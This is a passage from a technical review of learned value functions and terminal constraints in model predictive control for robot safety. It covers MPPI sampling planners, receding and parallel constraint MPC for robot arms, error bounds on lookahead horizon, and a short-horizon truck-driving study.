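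A task value fits more naturally in the terminal cost, where an error makes the motion less efficient but not unsafe. Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025) use a learned value this way, with known dynamics, in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*. They impose the safety limits as hard constraints within the horizon and consider problems where a formula gives the states from which the robot can continue safely, so safety doesn't depend on the learned value. In their pendulum task, planning further ahead made up for part of the error in the learned value. The total cost of a swing-up fell from 4.57 with a one-step plan to 4.50 with ten steps and 4.41 with twenty. With the learned value, the planner also moved a simulated point around an obstacle, where it otherwise got stuck in a corner.

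The condition at every step keeps most of the car's reserve, so a constant error in the critic takes longer to cause harm. With the optimistic critic, the true value could fall below zero after five steps of the fastest permitted decline, compared with one step under the terminal constraint. In that time the car may reach states where the critic is more accurate. But the condition compares two outputs of the critic, so it is sensitive to errors that change from one state to the next. Suppose the critic overestimates the value by 0.3 m now and is exact one step later. It gives the present state a value of 0.8 m, so the next state needs at least 0.64 m. Full braking achieves only 0.5 m, so the planner finds no valid action even though the car is safe.

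### Searching with random samples

Many solvers follow the derivatives of the model and the critic, and can get stuck in a poor local solution. Sampling-based planners avoid derivatives and only need to run the model forward. One of the most common is model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which repeats these steps:

1. Take the plan from the previous control step and shift it forward by one step.
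2. Make N copies of it and add random changes to their actions.
3. Run each copy through the model and compute its total cost J, including a large penalty for any unsafe state.
4. Give each copy a weight proportional to $e^{-J}$, scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Average the copies with these weights to get the new plan, and apply its first action.

The full formula adds a term to J that corrects for drawing the samples around the old plan. If three copies have total costs of 1, 2 and 5, their weights are 72%, 27% and 1%. An unsafe copy with a penalty of 100 gets practically zero weight.

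The cross-entropy method (CEM) instead gives equal weight to a fixed number of copies with the lowest J and ignores the rest. It then usually narrows the random changes to match the spread of the copies it kept, and samples again. Either method can serve as a safety filter if J is the distance between the plan's first action and the nominal one, plus the safety penalties.

The averaging carries the same risk as AutoSafe's blend of two actions, because the average of two safe plans that pass an obstacle on opposite sides can hit the obstacle. Yin and colleagues prove that the average is safe if every mixture of safe plans is safe, but they acknowledge that this assumption usually does not hold when there are obstacles.

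Sampling also wastes computation when few plans are safe. If only two of 30 copies avoid the obstacle, the new plan is the average of just those two, and the other 28 simulations contribute nothing. A stricter critic makes this worse because it rejects more copies.

### Neural Shield MPPI

Yin and colleagues designed Neural Shield MPPI to reduce this waste while using a learned critic to account for what happens beyond the horizon. It plans for the task and for safety together, so there is no separate nominal policy to filter. Its dynamics models are given rather than learned from scratch. The drone model uses physical equations. The car model is a standard vehicle model with two small networks, fitted to driving data, that correct the tyre forces and predict the acceleration of the rear wheels.

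The critic approximates the value of a fixed policy, and this value acts as a barrier function when it is exact. For that policy, Yin and colleagues used Shield MPPI, an earlier planner that treats the margin itself as the barrier function. To make the edge of the track easier to learn, they also raised the margin by 0.3 everywhere on the track and lowered it by 0.2 just outside. The margin then jumps from 0.3 to −0.2 at the edge, so a small fitting error no longer shifts the boundary.

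The planner advances all samples through the model together and enforces the barrier condition after each step. It moves any sample that has violated the condition to the state of a randomly chosen sample that still satisfies it, and the moved sample continues from there with its own remaining actions. If every sample has violated the condition, none moves, and the cost function favours those with the smallest violations.

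A toy problem shows how much resampling can help. Suppose each action in a 15-step plan has an even chance of being safe. Only one random plan in 32,768 is safe throughout, so a batch of 30 will almost certainly contain none. With resampling, about half the samples survive each step and the rest restart from the survivors. The chance that all 30 fail at any given step is about one in a billion. For a problem of this kind, Yin and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimated best plan grows exponentially with the horizon, and that resampling with many samples nearly removes this growth.

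In a driving simulation, Shield MPPI with only the resampling added needed 40 samples to match the collision rate that it had reached with 190 without the resampling.

They compared the complete planner with three others on an ordinary laptop processor. They simulated a one-fifth-scale racing car with a target speed of 12 m/s, and every planner used 30 samples and a horizon of 15 steps. In the table, a collision means the car touched the edge of the track, and a crash means it couldn't continue.

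| Planner | Crash rate | Collision rate | Plans per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Shield MPPI | 0.04 | 0.06 | 74 |
| Shield MPPI | 0.46 | 0.70 | 107 |
| MPPI | 0.98 | 1.00 | 130 |
| CEM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88 |

At 12 m/s, the car travels 16 cm between plans with Neural Shield MPPI and 9 cm with plain MPPI. The extra 7 cm is a small drawback for a method that avoids nearly all the crashes. The small number of samples favours a method designed to use samples well, but a planner that has to run on a modest processor is also limited to few samples.

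Neural Shield MPPI differs from Shield MPPI in both its critic and its resampling, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. On a harder track with obstacles, adding resampling to Shield MPPI greatly reduced its crashes, but Neural Shield MPPI still did better, so the learned critic seems to contribute too.

The drone test gives clearer evidence that the planner needs less lookahead. A simulated drone had to fly as fast as possible through a narrow corridor near the ground, with 200 samples per plan. Neural Shield MPPI never crashed, even at the shortest horizon of ten steps, while Shield MPPI avoided crashes consistently only with longer horizons. At ten steps, Neural Shield MPPI started to descend before its predicted paths touched any obstacle, but Shield MPPI kept flying towards the obstacles beyond its horizon.

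As the horizon grew, the success rate of Neural Shield MPPI first rose and then fell, because at long horizons the drone stayed safe but didn't get through the corridor. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the growing variance of the sampled estimate, which resampling reduces but doesn't eliminate.

Yin and colleagues also tested the planners on the real racing car. They first reversed the cost of unsafe states so that it rewarded crashing. Plain MPPI and Shield MPPI both crashed at or before the first turn, while Neural Shield MPPI completed ten laps without a collision, though the car visibly swerved. When they instead set the target speed too high, plain MPPI crashed at the second turn, Shield MPPI crashed at the seventh, and Neural Shield MPPI did not crash. These tests show that the safety terms can override a badly wrong objective, but a few runs on one track are not enough to estimate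 a failure rate reliably.

### Why a learned terminal set breaks recursive feasibility

Many planners with a terminal set have no separate fallback controller, so they depend on recursive feasibility, the property that a safe plan now guarantees a safe plan at every later step. The usual proof builds the next plan from the current one. Suppose the current plan visits x₁, x₂, …, x_H, and x_H lies in the terminal set. After the first action, the system is at x₁, and the rest of the plan still leads to x_H. The new plan needs one more action at the end, which must keep the system in the terminal set. Such an action always exists if the set is control-invariant.

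A learned set almost never has this property exactly, even if the builder makes it very cautious. Suppose the car's learned set requires no reserve at speeds above 7.9 m/s but a metre of reserve at 7.9 m/s and below. Every state in this set is safe. A car at 8 m/s with half a metre of reserve is in the set, but no action keeps it in the set. If it brakes by less than 1 m/s², its speed stays above 7.9 m/s but its reserve falls below zero. If it brakes harder, its speed drops into the range where the set requires a metre. The planner then has no valid plan, although the car could easily stop.

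In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) measured how common such states are in two learned sets for a robot arm. For 100,000 states near the boundary of each set, they used a solver to look for an action that would keep the arm inside. It found none for 0.91% of the states in one set and 0.72% in the other. An arm that replans 200 times a second and works near the boundary would probably reach one of these states soon.

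### Letting the constraint move along the plan

A plan can be safe even if it ends outside the learned set. If any later state in the plan lies in the set, the robot can at least get that far safely. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023) built a planner on this observation in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*.

Suppose the horizon is 20 steps and the last state of the current plan lies in the set. One control step later, that state is 19 steps away, and the rest of the old plan leads to it. If the model is exact, the planner can therefore require the 19th state to lie in the set, and the problem will still have a solution. At the next control step it requires this of the 18th state, and so on. Meanwhile, a penalty pulls the last state of the plan towards the set. When the solver finds a plan whose last state is in the set, the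 hard constraint moves back to the 20th state and the process repeats.

So the planner gets up to 20 attempts to find a new plan that ends in the set, while an ordinary terminal constraint allows only one. In 2023, Lunardi and colleagues argued that this gives recursive feasibility under a condition weaker than control invariance. The robot only has to be able to return to the set within H steps from any state in it, and it can leave the set in between.

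Their proof, which the 2026 paper corrects, wrongly assumed that the planned state under the hard constraint stays the same between control steps. The planner may choose a different one each time. Suppose the robot can return to the set only after exactly two steps from some states in it, and only after exactly three from others. When the constraint reaches step 18, two steps of the plan remain, but the planner may have chosen a state that needs three. One control step later, three steps remain, but the new plan may go through a state that needs two. The plan's last state could miss the set every time until the countdown ends. The corrected condition requires one number K, no larger than H, such that the robot can return from every state in the set in exactly K steps.

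### Stopping safely when the planner finds nothing

Nobody can guarantee even the weaker condition for a neural network, so Lunardi and colleagues added a safe-abort routine. If the countdown is about to end, the robot follows its latest valid plan to the state in the learned set. Before it arrives, a separate computation finds a path from that state to a standstill, which the robot then follows. The routine resembles Wabersich and Zeilinger's fallback, but it computes a stopping path when needed instead of using a controller prepared in advance.

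The routine requires that every state in the learned set allow the robot to stop safely and that the solver find the stopping path in time. The set doesn't have to be invariant. Shrinking it can make the first condition more likely to hold. In this system, a network uses the arm's position and direction of motion to predict the highest joint speed from which it can still stop, and the planner reduces that speed by a fixed percentage.

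The 2023 test used a simulated arm with three joints and known dynamics. The target lay close to the limit of one joint, so an arm that moved too fast would hit the limit. Each controller ran from the same 100 starting positions with a horizon of 35 steps of 5 ms. The first three columns of results use a speed reduction of 2%, and the last uses 10%:

| Controller | Reached target | Stopped safely | Violated a limit | Violated, 10% reduction |
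|---|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal constraint | 69 | – | 31 | 31 |
| Terminal penalty | 69 | – | 31 | 31 |
| Terminal penalty and abort | 70 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Terminal constraint and abort | 70 | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Receding constraint and abort | 77 | 18 | 5 | 3 |

The penalty alone prevented no violations. In one run that Lunardi and colleagues examined, the planner allowed a small violation of the terminal condition, and the arm continued towards the target and hit the joint limit. With the abort routine, the same controller stopped the arm in time. The receding constraint then removed most of the remaining violations and let the arm reach the target more often.

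The solver was not yet fast enough for the receding planner, which has only one 5 ms step to compute the stopping path. The computation took up to 80 ms. The other two controllers with an abort routine had up to 34 steps, or 170 ms, and needed at most 130 ms. The simulation therefore shows how well the receding planner would do if the stopping path were available at once.

### Trying every position at once

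The receding planner tries only two positions for the safe-set constraint in each plan, whereas *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) tries every position. It solves H separate problems in parallel, each with the constraint at a different step, and uses the plan that stays connected to the learned set for longest.

They repeated the arm test with 500 starting positions for each of three speed reductions: 2%, 10% and 15%. The parallel planner reached the target more often than the receding one, by 4, 8.2 and 11.6 percentage points respectively. Its violation rate was 1.8 points higher at 2%, 1.4 points higher at 10% and 0.6 points lower at 15%. At the same setting, the extra computation mostly increased task completion and did little to improve safety.

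Increasing the speed reduction from 2% to 15% mattered more, cutting the parallel planner's violations from 13.4% to 1.8% of runs. At 2%, the safe abort failed in 91% of the cases where the planner needed it, compared with 37% at 15%. With the smaller reduction, the network too often classified states as safe when the arm could no longer stop.

A processor with fewer cores can test only some positions. Fontanari and colleagues always included the one the previous plan showed to be reachable. When they spaced the others evenly or placed them near the end of the horizon, four cores were enough to outperform the receding planner. Choosing the positions where the previous plan had come closest to satisfying the constraint worked worst.

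### What changed in 2026

In their 2026 paper, Lunardi and colleagues use a more realistic arm with obstacles around it, still with known dynamics. They also solve the timing problem of the safe abort. The learned set now contains only states from which the arm can stop within 45 steps, and the solver improves an initial guess once instead of running until it converges. Over 423 aborts, the solver took 1.7 ms on average and less than 5 ms in 99.8% of cases.

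In the main simulation, the arm moved four of its joints and had to reach a point near a ball and the ground without hitting either. Each controller ran 400 times. With a horizon of 15 steps, plain MPC failed in almost 70% of runs. With 45 steps and a speed reduction above 30%, the receding planner failed in less than 2%.

A simple alternative that required every plan to end at a standstill, a terminal set that needs no learning, never failed in this test. The planners with learned sets were slightly less safe but performed better. Their total penalty for distance from the target and control effort stayed between about 15% and 18% above the lowest possible, while the standstill rule's was always more than 30% above it.

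Lunardi and colleagues also checked how nearly each learned set satisfied the weaker conditions. These are the shares of the 100,000 boundary states at which the solver could not meet each one:

| Condition | Four-joint set | Five-joint set |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the set at every step | 0.91% | 0.72% |
| Return after the same number of steps from every state (receding planner) | 0.69% | 0.56% |
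| Condition for the parallel planner | 0.02% | 0.07% |

The parallel planner's condition requires that, for at least one value of r, any state from which the robot can reach the set in exactly r steps also allows it to reach the set at some later step within the horizon. The two sets came much closer to meeting this condition than to being invariant. The receding planner's corrected condition was only a little easier to meet than invariance, so that planner's good results probably come more from its repeated attempts and the abort routine than from the theorem.

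Errors in the robot's assumed masses and inertias made every planner fail more often, except the standstill one. With errors of up to 10% and small safety margins around the obstacles, the receding and parallel planners failed about 10% less often than plain MPC and the planners with a terminal constraint.

The receding planner also ran on a real arm with six joints, which followed a box in a person's hand. The person deliberately led the arm towards obstacles, but the arm touched none of them and stayed within its joint limits. Because the joints had strong friction, Lunardi and colleagues planned each step from the previous prediction instead of the arm's measured state, and the arm's own controller followed the planned motion. The trial therefore doesn't test whether the planner can correct for a difference between the model and the arm. The solver finished within the 10 ms control step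 at least 99% of the time, but the complete control loop, written in Python, did so only 92% of the time. They expect a compiled version to be faster.

### Terminal sets for surroundings the robot has just seen

Those networks only work for one arrangement of obstacles. Generating the training data on a 32-core computer took about ten hours for the four-joint arm and 72 hours for the five-joint arm with its window-shaped obstacle. A robot that moves through unknown buildings needs a new terminal set every time its view changes.

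*Learning Maximal Safe Sets Using Hypernetworks for MPC-based Local Trajectory Planning* (2024) produces a critic while the robot is running. A large network, called a hypernetwork, takes the robot's current observation of its surroundings and outputs the weights of a much smaller network, the critic, which estimates the safety value of a state. The planner can evaluate the critic many times during each search, while the hypernetwork has to run only when the observation changes. The paper reports that using the critic as a terminal constraint improved safety and recursive feasibility, especially with short horizons.

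*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026), a dissertation published in October, develops this approach further. The training values come from a grid solver, which takes seconds to minutes for each arrangement of obstacles and so is too slow to keep up with a moving robot.

Derajić makes the network's task easier by having it learn only the difference between the margin and the safety value:

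$$V(x) = l(x) - r(x), \qquad r(x) \ge 0$$

The robot computes the margin directly from its map as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the network estimates the correction r. For the braking car, the correction is its stopping distance, v²/10. It is 10 m at 10 m/s wherever the wall is, so the network doesn't need to learn the wall's position.

Since the correction can't be negative, the estimated value never exceeds the margin. A state inside a mapped obstacle therefore always gets a negative value, however badly the network performs. Yin and colleagues get the same protection by taking the minimum of the margin and the critic's output. Neither method prevents the network from underestimating the stopping distance, so the planner can still accept a state from which the car can't stop in time.

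Moving obstacles will be somewhere else by the time the robot reaches the end of its plan, so *Residual Neural Terminal Constraint for MPC-based Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments* (2025) estimates the safe set for that later moment. It gives the hypernetwork a sequence of maps, each showing the distance to the obstacles at one time. The resulting value covers only the period for which the robot has predicted the obstacles' motion. Derajić points out that the safe set is not generally invariant after that period, so the terminal constraint no longer gives the usual guarantee of recursive feasibility.

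In simulations and in experiments with ground and flying robots, Derajić's methods avoided collisions better than constraints based on distance alone or designed by hand. The advantage was largest with short horizons and moving obstacles. For robots with too many state variables for a grid, Derajić replaced the solver with a search over extreme actions, such as full braking or full steering. For many systems, the safest action at any moment is one of these extremes. Derajić used data from this search to train critics for systems with up to 13 state variables.

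All these sets depend on what the robot's sensors can see. If a new obstacle comes into view from behind a corner, the terminal set changes immediately, and a plan that ended safely a moment ago may now end in a collision. This can include the old plan that the robot would normally fall back on.

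## Choosing how many steps to look ahead

A longer lookahead makes a filter depend less on the critic and more on the model. The systems described so far look between one and 100 steps ahead. Several papers bound the harm that model error and critic error can each do at a given horizon H, though mostly for planners that maximise a task reward.

### A perfect model and an imperfect critic

Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, studied POLO, a planner with an exact model and a learned task value at the end of each plan. If that value is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_v$, their bound says that the planner loses at most

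$$\frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon_v}{1-\gamma^H}$$

in discounted reward compared with the best possible policy. The value of the last state counts $\gamma^H$ times in a plan's score. An error there can make a bad plan look $\gamma^H\varepsilon_v$ better than it is and the best plan $\gamma^H\varepsilon_v$ worse, so choosing the wrong one costs at most twice that amount. The next plan, H steps later, can lose as much again, discounted by $\gamma^H$, and adding up all these losses gives the denominator. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 times $\varepsilon_v$ for a one-step plan, 19 times for ten steps and 2.2 times for 64.

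That sum applies to a planner that carries out all H actions before it plans again. POLO replans after every action, so the bound can fail. Suppose a robot outside a door loses 1.6 points for each step it waits and none for going in. Let γ be 0.9 and H be 2, and let the learned value be 1 point too high in the doorway and 1 point too low in the room behind it. A plan to go in at once ends in the room and scores −0.81. A plan to wait one step and then go in ends in the doorway and scores −1.6 + 0.81 = −0.79. The robot therefore waits, and because it gets the same two scores each time it replans, it never goes in. Its total discounted loss is 16 points, while the bound is 8.5.

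A correct bound for constant replanning has 1 − γ in the denominator. The planner is equivalent to a one-step planner whose critic has already gone through H − 1 exact lookahead steps, which shrink its error to $\gamma^{H-1}\varepsilon_v$. The standard one-step bound then gives $2\gamma^H\varepsilon_v/(1-\gamma)$, or 16.2 points for the robot at the door. With γ = 0.99 and 64 steps, this is 105 times $\varepsilon_v$, compared with 2.2 times under the original formula. A longer horizon still always helps when the model is exact, but much less than the original formula implies.

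### LOOP adds the model's error

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, extended the bound to a learned model. Their planner, LOOP, loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,t\,\varepsilon_m \;+\; \gamma^H H\,\varepsilon_m V_{\max} \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon_p}{2} \;+\; \gamma^H\varepsilon_v\right]$$

- $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's largest one-step error, measured as total variation distance. This is the most by which the model and the real system can differ in the probability of any set of next states.
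- The first term covers the rewards inside the horizon. After t steps, the predicted and real state distributions can differ by up to $t\varepsilon_m$, and each reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$.
- The second term covers the last state. The distributions can differ there by up to $H\varepsilon_m$, and the learned value lies between 0 and $V_{\max}$.
- $\varepsilon_p$ is the amount by which the search falls short of the best plan under the model.
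- The last term is the critic's own error, as in POLO's bound.

Sikchi and colleagues state that their proof leaves out replanning. They interpret the result as a trade-off, in which lookahead reduces the effect of critic errors and adds an effect of model errors. The formula also seems to imply that the model's part grows with H. In the usual worst case it doesn't. A policy that earned the highest reward forever would collect $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so take that as $V_{\max}$. The two model terms then combine, because

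$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t + \frac{H\gamma^H}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^H)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The factor $1-\gamma^H$ cancels against the denominator of the bound, and the model's part becomes

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}\varepsilon_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for every H. A planner that carries out whole plans predicts each real step exactly once, whether it makes many short plans or a few long ones. The critic's part keeps shrinking as H grows, so the bound has no best finite horizon.

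Replanning at every step doesn't make an intermediate horizon best either. With a perfect search, the bound is 2/(1 − γ) times a weighted average of the critic's error $\varepsilon_v$, with weight $\gamma^H$, and the model-error term $\gamma R_{\max}\varepsilon_m/(1-\gamma)^2$, with weight $1-\gamma^H$. The longest horizon therefore minimizes the bound if the critic's error is larger than the model-error term, and otherwise the shortest does.

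LOOP's bound is lowest at a finite horizon if the values are capped below their usual maximum. Suppose γ is 0.95 and $R_{\max}$ is 1, so the usual maximum is 20, but the builder knows that no value exceeds 10. With $\varepsilon_m$ = 0.01, $\varepsilon_v$ = 2 and a perfect search, the bound is lowest at about 36 steps. Its value there is 7.0, which is only slightly below the 7.6 for an infinite lookahead but far below the 80 for a single step.

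The search can also get worse as plans get longer, which makes $\varepsilon_p$ grow with H. In *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020) tested the sampling planner MPPI on a simulated cart that had to swing up a pole. With an exact model and no critic, MPPI did better with 32 steps than with 64, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising long plans. Yin and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their drone's success rate fell at long horizons.

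Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove a bound in which the part due to model error does grow with H, because their estimate is rougher. Their bound applies the error that can build up by step H to every step of the plan, whereas LOOP's applies to the reward at each step t only the error that can build up by then.

None of these formulas gives a usable number for a typical robot. With γ = 0.99, the model-error part of LOOP's bound exceeds the largest possible return once $\varepsilon_m$ is above about 0.5%. Small prediction errors can also produce a large total variation distance. A deterministic model that misplaces a robot by one millimetre has a distance of 1, the maximum, because it gives the real next state zero probability.

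### A failure critic and a fixed plan

A safety filter needs a bound on the error in its score rather than on lost reward. For a failure critic and a fixed plan, such a bound follows from the definition of F. The closest published result is a lemma by Bhardwaj and colleagues, which compares a fixed policy's cost over H steps in the model with its cost in reality.

Here, let $\varepsilon_m$ be the chance, at each step, that the predicted next state stops matching the real one, and let $\varepsilon_v$ be the critic's largest error. The chance of a mismatch somewhere in H steps is at most $H\varepsilon_m$. After a mismatch the score can be wrong by up to 1, since it lies between 0 and 1. Without one, the lookahead ends in the real state, and the critic's error counts $\gamma^H$ times. The total error is therefore at most

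$$H\varepsilon_m + \gamma^H\varepsilon_v$$

This bound can have a best horizon, because its first part grows steadily while the second shrinks. It is too loose, however, if the filter also discounts failures inside the horizon. When the first mismatch comes at step t, neither the real nor the predicted plan has failed before then, so both scores are at most $\gamma^t$ and can't differ by more. Adding this up over the steps gives a tighter bound:

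$$\varepsilon_m\,\frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^H)}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^H\varepsilon_v$$

The table compares the two for γ = 0.95 and $\varepsilon_v$ = 0.3:

| Model error per step | Best H, first bound | First bound at that H | Tighter bound at that H | Tighter bound, endless lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 22 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

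The tighter bound is again a weighted average, so the best choice under it is either the longest possible lookahead or none. The first bound is the right one for a filter that scores every failure within the horizon as 1, no matter when it occurs.

Both bounds assume the same chance of a mismatch at every step. In practice the model's errors compound, so later steps are more likely to go wrong, and then even the tighter bound can have a best horizon. One more step adds $\gamma^{H+1}$ times the chance that the prediction first goes wrong there, and it reduces the critic's part by $\gamma^H(1-\gamma)\varepsilon_v$. Looking further ahead therefore pays as long as the chance of a first mismatch at the next step is below

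$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\varepsilon_v$$

which is 1.6% with the numbers above. If that chance is 0.2% at the first step and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each further step, the lookahead should stop after seven steps.

Even at the best horizon, the error in a filter's score can be as large as its threshold. If the filter rejects scores above 0.2 and the score can be 0.16 too low, it can accept an action with a true score of 0.36. Model exploitation makes this worse for a filter that searches over plans, because the model is more likely to be wrong about the plans the filter picks than about a random plan.

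### A safety value has no discount to shrink the error

The undiscounted score S is a minimum, with no factor of $\gamma^H$ on the critic's value, so lookahead doesn't shrink a uniform error in the critic. Suppose the critic's value is 0.8 m too high in every state and the model is exact. For the car that coasts for one step at 10.5 m from the wall, the filter computes −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3 m whether it looks ahead one, five or ten steps. The score turns negative only when the lookahead includes the 17th predicted margin, which is −0.1 m, and by then the filter is detecting the crash from the model alone.

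A longer lookahead can therefore help with a safety value in two ways. It can reach states where the critic is more accurate, or it can include a margin low enough to decide the outcome. The next table shows the first effect together with a model error. The critic overestimates the value by 0.8 m at 10 m/s. This error falls steadily to 0.1 m at 7.2 m/s and stays there at lower speeds. The model uses a braking deceleration of 5.2 m/s², but the car's actual deceleration is 5 m/s². The true value is −0.5 m, so a positive score would lead the filter to allow a crash.

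| Horizon | Error from the model | Error from the critic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0.80 m | +0.30 m |
| 3 | 0.08 m | 0.54 m | +0.12 m |
| 5 | 0.14 m | 0.28 m | −0.08 m |
| 7 | 0.20 m | 0.10 m | −0.20 m |
| 12 | 0.31 m | 0.10 m | −0.09 m |
| 16 | 0.37 m | 0.10 m | −0.03 m |

The best horizon is seven steps. Each step beyond that adds model error without reaching a state where the critic is more accurate. If the critic's error were the same at all speeds, one step would be best until the lookahead was long enough to reach the wall. The builder therefore needs to know how the critic's error changes along the path, which can't be learned from a single worst-case figure.

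### Horizons with exact and learned models

The experiments with POLO fit the theory for an exact model. Lowrey and colleagues had a simulated humanoid stand up from the floor and a five-fingered hand turn a cube. POLO outperformed the same planner without a learned value at every horizon they compared. They then enlarged the humanoid's head without retraining the value function, which made its estimates worse, and found that longer horizons partly made up for this. When the planner used only the value function, with no rewards along the way, a 64-step plan still got the humanoid to stand, but choosing each action greedily did not work well.

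With a learned model, the advantage of long horizons mostly disappears. Hong, Pajarinen and Peters (2019), in *Model-based Lookahead Reinforcement Learning*, tested horizons of 2, 5 and 20 steps on four simulated movement tasks. Adding a learned task value at the end of the lookahead improved the results at each horizon, but 20 steps did about as well as five. They suggest that compounding model errors cancelled the benefit of the longer horizon, and they contrast this with POLO. The cross-entropy planner, one of their comparison methods, found the plans with the highest predicted return, but on the two harder tasks its real returns were surprisingly low, and it did worse than random sampling.

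LOOP looked three steps ahead in its main experiments and learned its model and its task value from the same data. It learned from far less data than the method that trained the value, and a planner that also looked three steps ahead but had no terminal value did poorly.

Sikchi and colleagues also tested LOOP on fixed datasets with horizons of 2, 4 and 10 steps. Across 24 combinations of dataset and learning method, two steps worked best in 14, four in nine and ten in one. How far the planner could stray from the learned policy mattered more than the horizon. On one dataset for a hopping robot, the policy scored 66 without planning and 86 when the planner sampled actions from it. When most samples came from the previous plan instead and the planner refined them five times, the score fell to 15, probably because the search reached states whose value the critic overestimated.

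SafeLOOP, the version with a safety constraint, looked eight steps ahead. It accepts a plan only if all five of its models predict zero cost over those steps. The learned value at the end covers only reward, so a collision at step nine doesn't affect the constraint. In two simulated navigation tasks, the average cost per episode still fell below 10, compared with the benchmark's usual limit of 25, but it did not reach zero.

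In a third task, a small simulated car had to drive fast around a circle of radius 1 m without leaving a circle of radius 1.2 m. SafeLOOP learned to drift safely and had the fewest violations during training. The same planner without the terminal task value never learned to drift, because the benefit of starting a drift lay beyond its horizon. This is good evidence for adding a terminal task value to a short plan. A safety critic on the last state could have similarly extended the constraint beyond the horizon, but Sikchi and colleagues did not test one.

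### Averaging over all horizons

Instead of choosing one horizon, a planner can combine the estimates from all of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues do this in a method called MPQ(λ). If $Q_i$ is the estimate from i model steps followed by the critic, the combined estimate is

$$Q^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\lambda^i Q_i + \lambda^H Q_H$$

With λ = 0 the planner uses only the critic, and with λ = 1 it uses only the full H-step lookahead. With λ = 0.8 and a long H, the weights on successive horizons are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, and the average horizon is four steps. The planner simulates each plan once instead of running a separate search for each horizon. It evaluates the critic at every predicted state and adds up the differences between successive estimates, weighted by $(\gamma\lambda)^i$.

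Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on the cart and pole with a model that had half the true masses and a maximum horizon of 64 steps. Many values of λ beat plain MPPI with the same wrong model. Results were poor at λ = 0.95 and 1, where errors in the long predictions dominated, and began to worsen when λ was below 0.6. The values 0.95 and 0.6 correspond to average horizons of about 18 and 1.5 steps. The best schedule began at λ = 1, while the critic was still untrained, and lowered λ as the critic improved. This worked better than tuning a fixed horizon.

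The method also worked with wrong masses and friction when a simulated hand had to turn a pen. Its success rate was more than 30% above that of plain planning with the same errors. When mass, inertia and friction were set to twice their true values, it no longer did as well as planning with the exact model.

None of these tasks had safety constraints, which Bhardwaj and colleagues leave to future work. The average suits a failure critic, whose score is an expected value. It is riskier with a safety value, because several optimistic scores from short horizons can outweigh one long prediction that ends in the wall.

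### A truck that looks up to five steps ahead

*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand et al., 2026) gives one of the clearest comparisons of short horizons. A simulated truck drives on a three-lane highway among vehicles that react to it. Every 0.2 s, a planner chooses the truck's acceleration and lane, using a hand-built model in which the other vehicles keep their current lane and acceleration. A network trained by reinforcement learning estimates the cost after the last step of the lookahead. That cost includes a heavy penalty for collisions and a penalty for short gaps, but also penalties for lane changes and deviations from the target speed, so the network learns a task value rather than a measure of safety alone.

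Each setting ran for 100 episodes, with and without noise in the measurements of the other vehicles. With noise, the planner kept larger gaps in later steps to allow for growing uncertainty. Each cell gives the collision rate and the average cost per step:

| Horizon | No terminal cost, noise | Learned cost, noise | Learned cost, no noise | Time per step, learned cost, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
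| 1 | 86%, 234,519 | 0%, 1,475 | 0%, 883 | 29 ms |
| 2 | 0%, 1,769 | 0%, 585 | 0%, 257 | 53 ms |
| 3 | 0%, 830 | 0%, 329 | 1%, 1,015 | 92 ms |
| 4 | 0%, 1,259 | 0%, 979 | 0%, 300 | 161 ms |
| 5 | 0%, 754 | 1%, 1,872 | 2%, 2,178 | 176 ms |

The learned cost made the biggest difference with one step of lookahead, where it prevented every collision. The truck also drove more slowly with it, at about 21 m/s compared with 22 to 23 m/s for the plain planner at two or more steps. The lower speed probably accounts for part of the safety.

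Hamze and colleagues recommend looking three steps ahead, which had the lowest cost under noise. Without noise, two steps had the lowest cost. The evidence for either number is weak. Under noise, the costs at two and three steps differ by 256, and the reported spread between episodes implies a standard error of about 200 for that difference, if the episodes are independent. Some averages are also dominated by a single collision, which accounts for most of the high cost at three steps without noise, for example. The results more clearly favour two or three steps over one, and give no reason to use five.

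The discount can't explain the gain from one step to three, because with γ = 0.98, three steps reduce the weight of a uniform critic error by only 6%. The rest of the gain must come from the explicit costs of the first few steps or from the critic's accuracy in the states the lookahead reaches. The network also drove well without planning. Choosing each action directly from it gave no collisions and a cost of 551, lower than every planned version under noise except the three-step one.

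Hamze and colleagues also replaced the network with a simulated driver that continued from the end of the plan for another 10 or 20 steps. Under noise, the 20-step version had more collisions than the 10-step version at every planning horizon, and higher costs in most cases. With three-step plans, for example, the collision rates were 4% and 1%. The surrounding vehicles never changed lane in the simulation, so looking further ahead meant relying on that assumption for longer.

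### Changing the horizon from state to state

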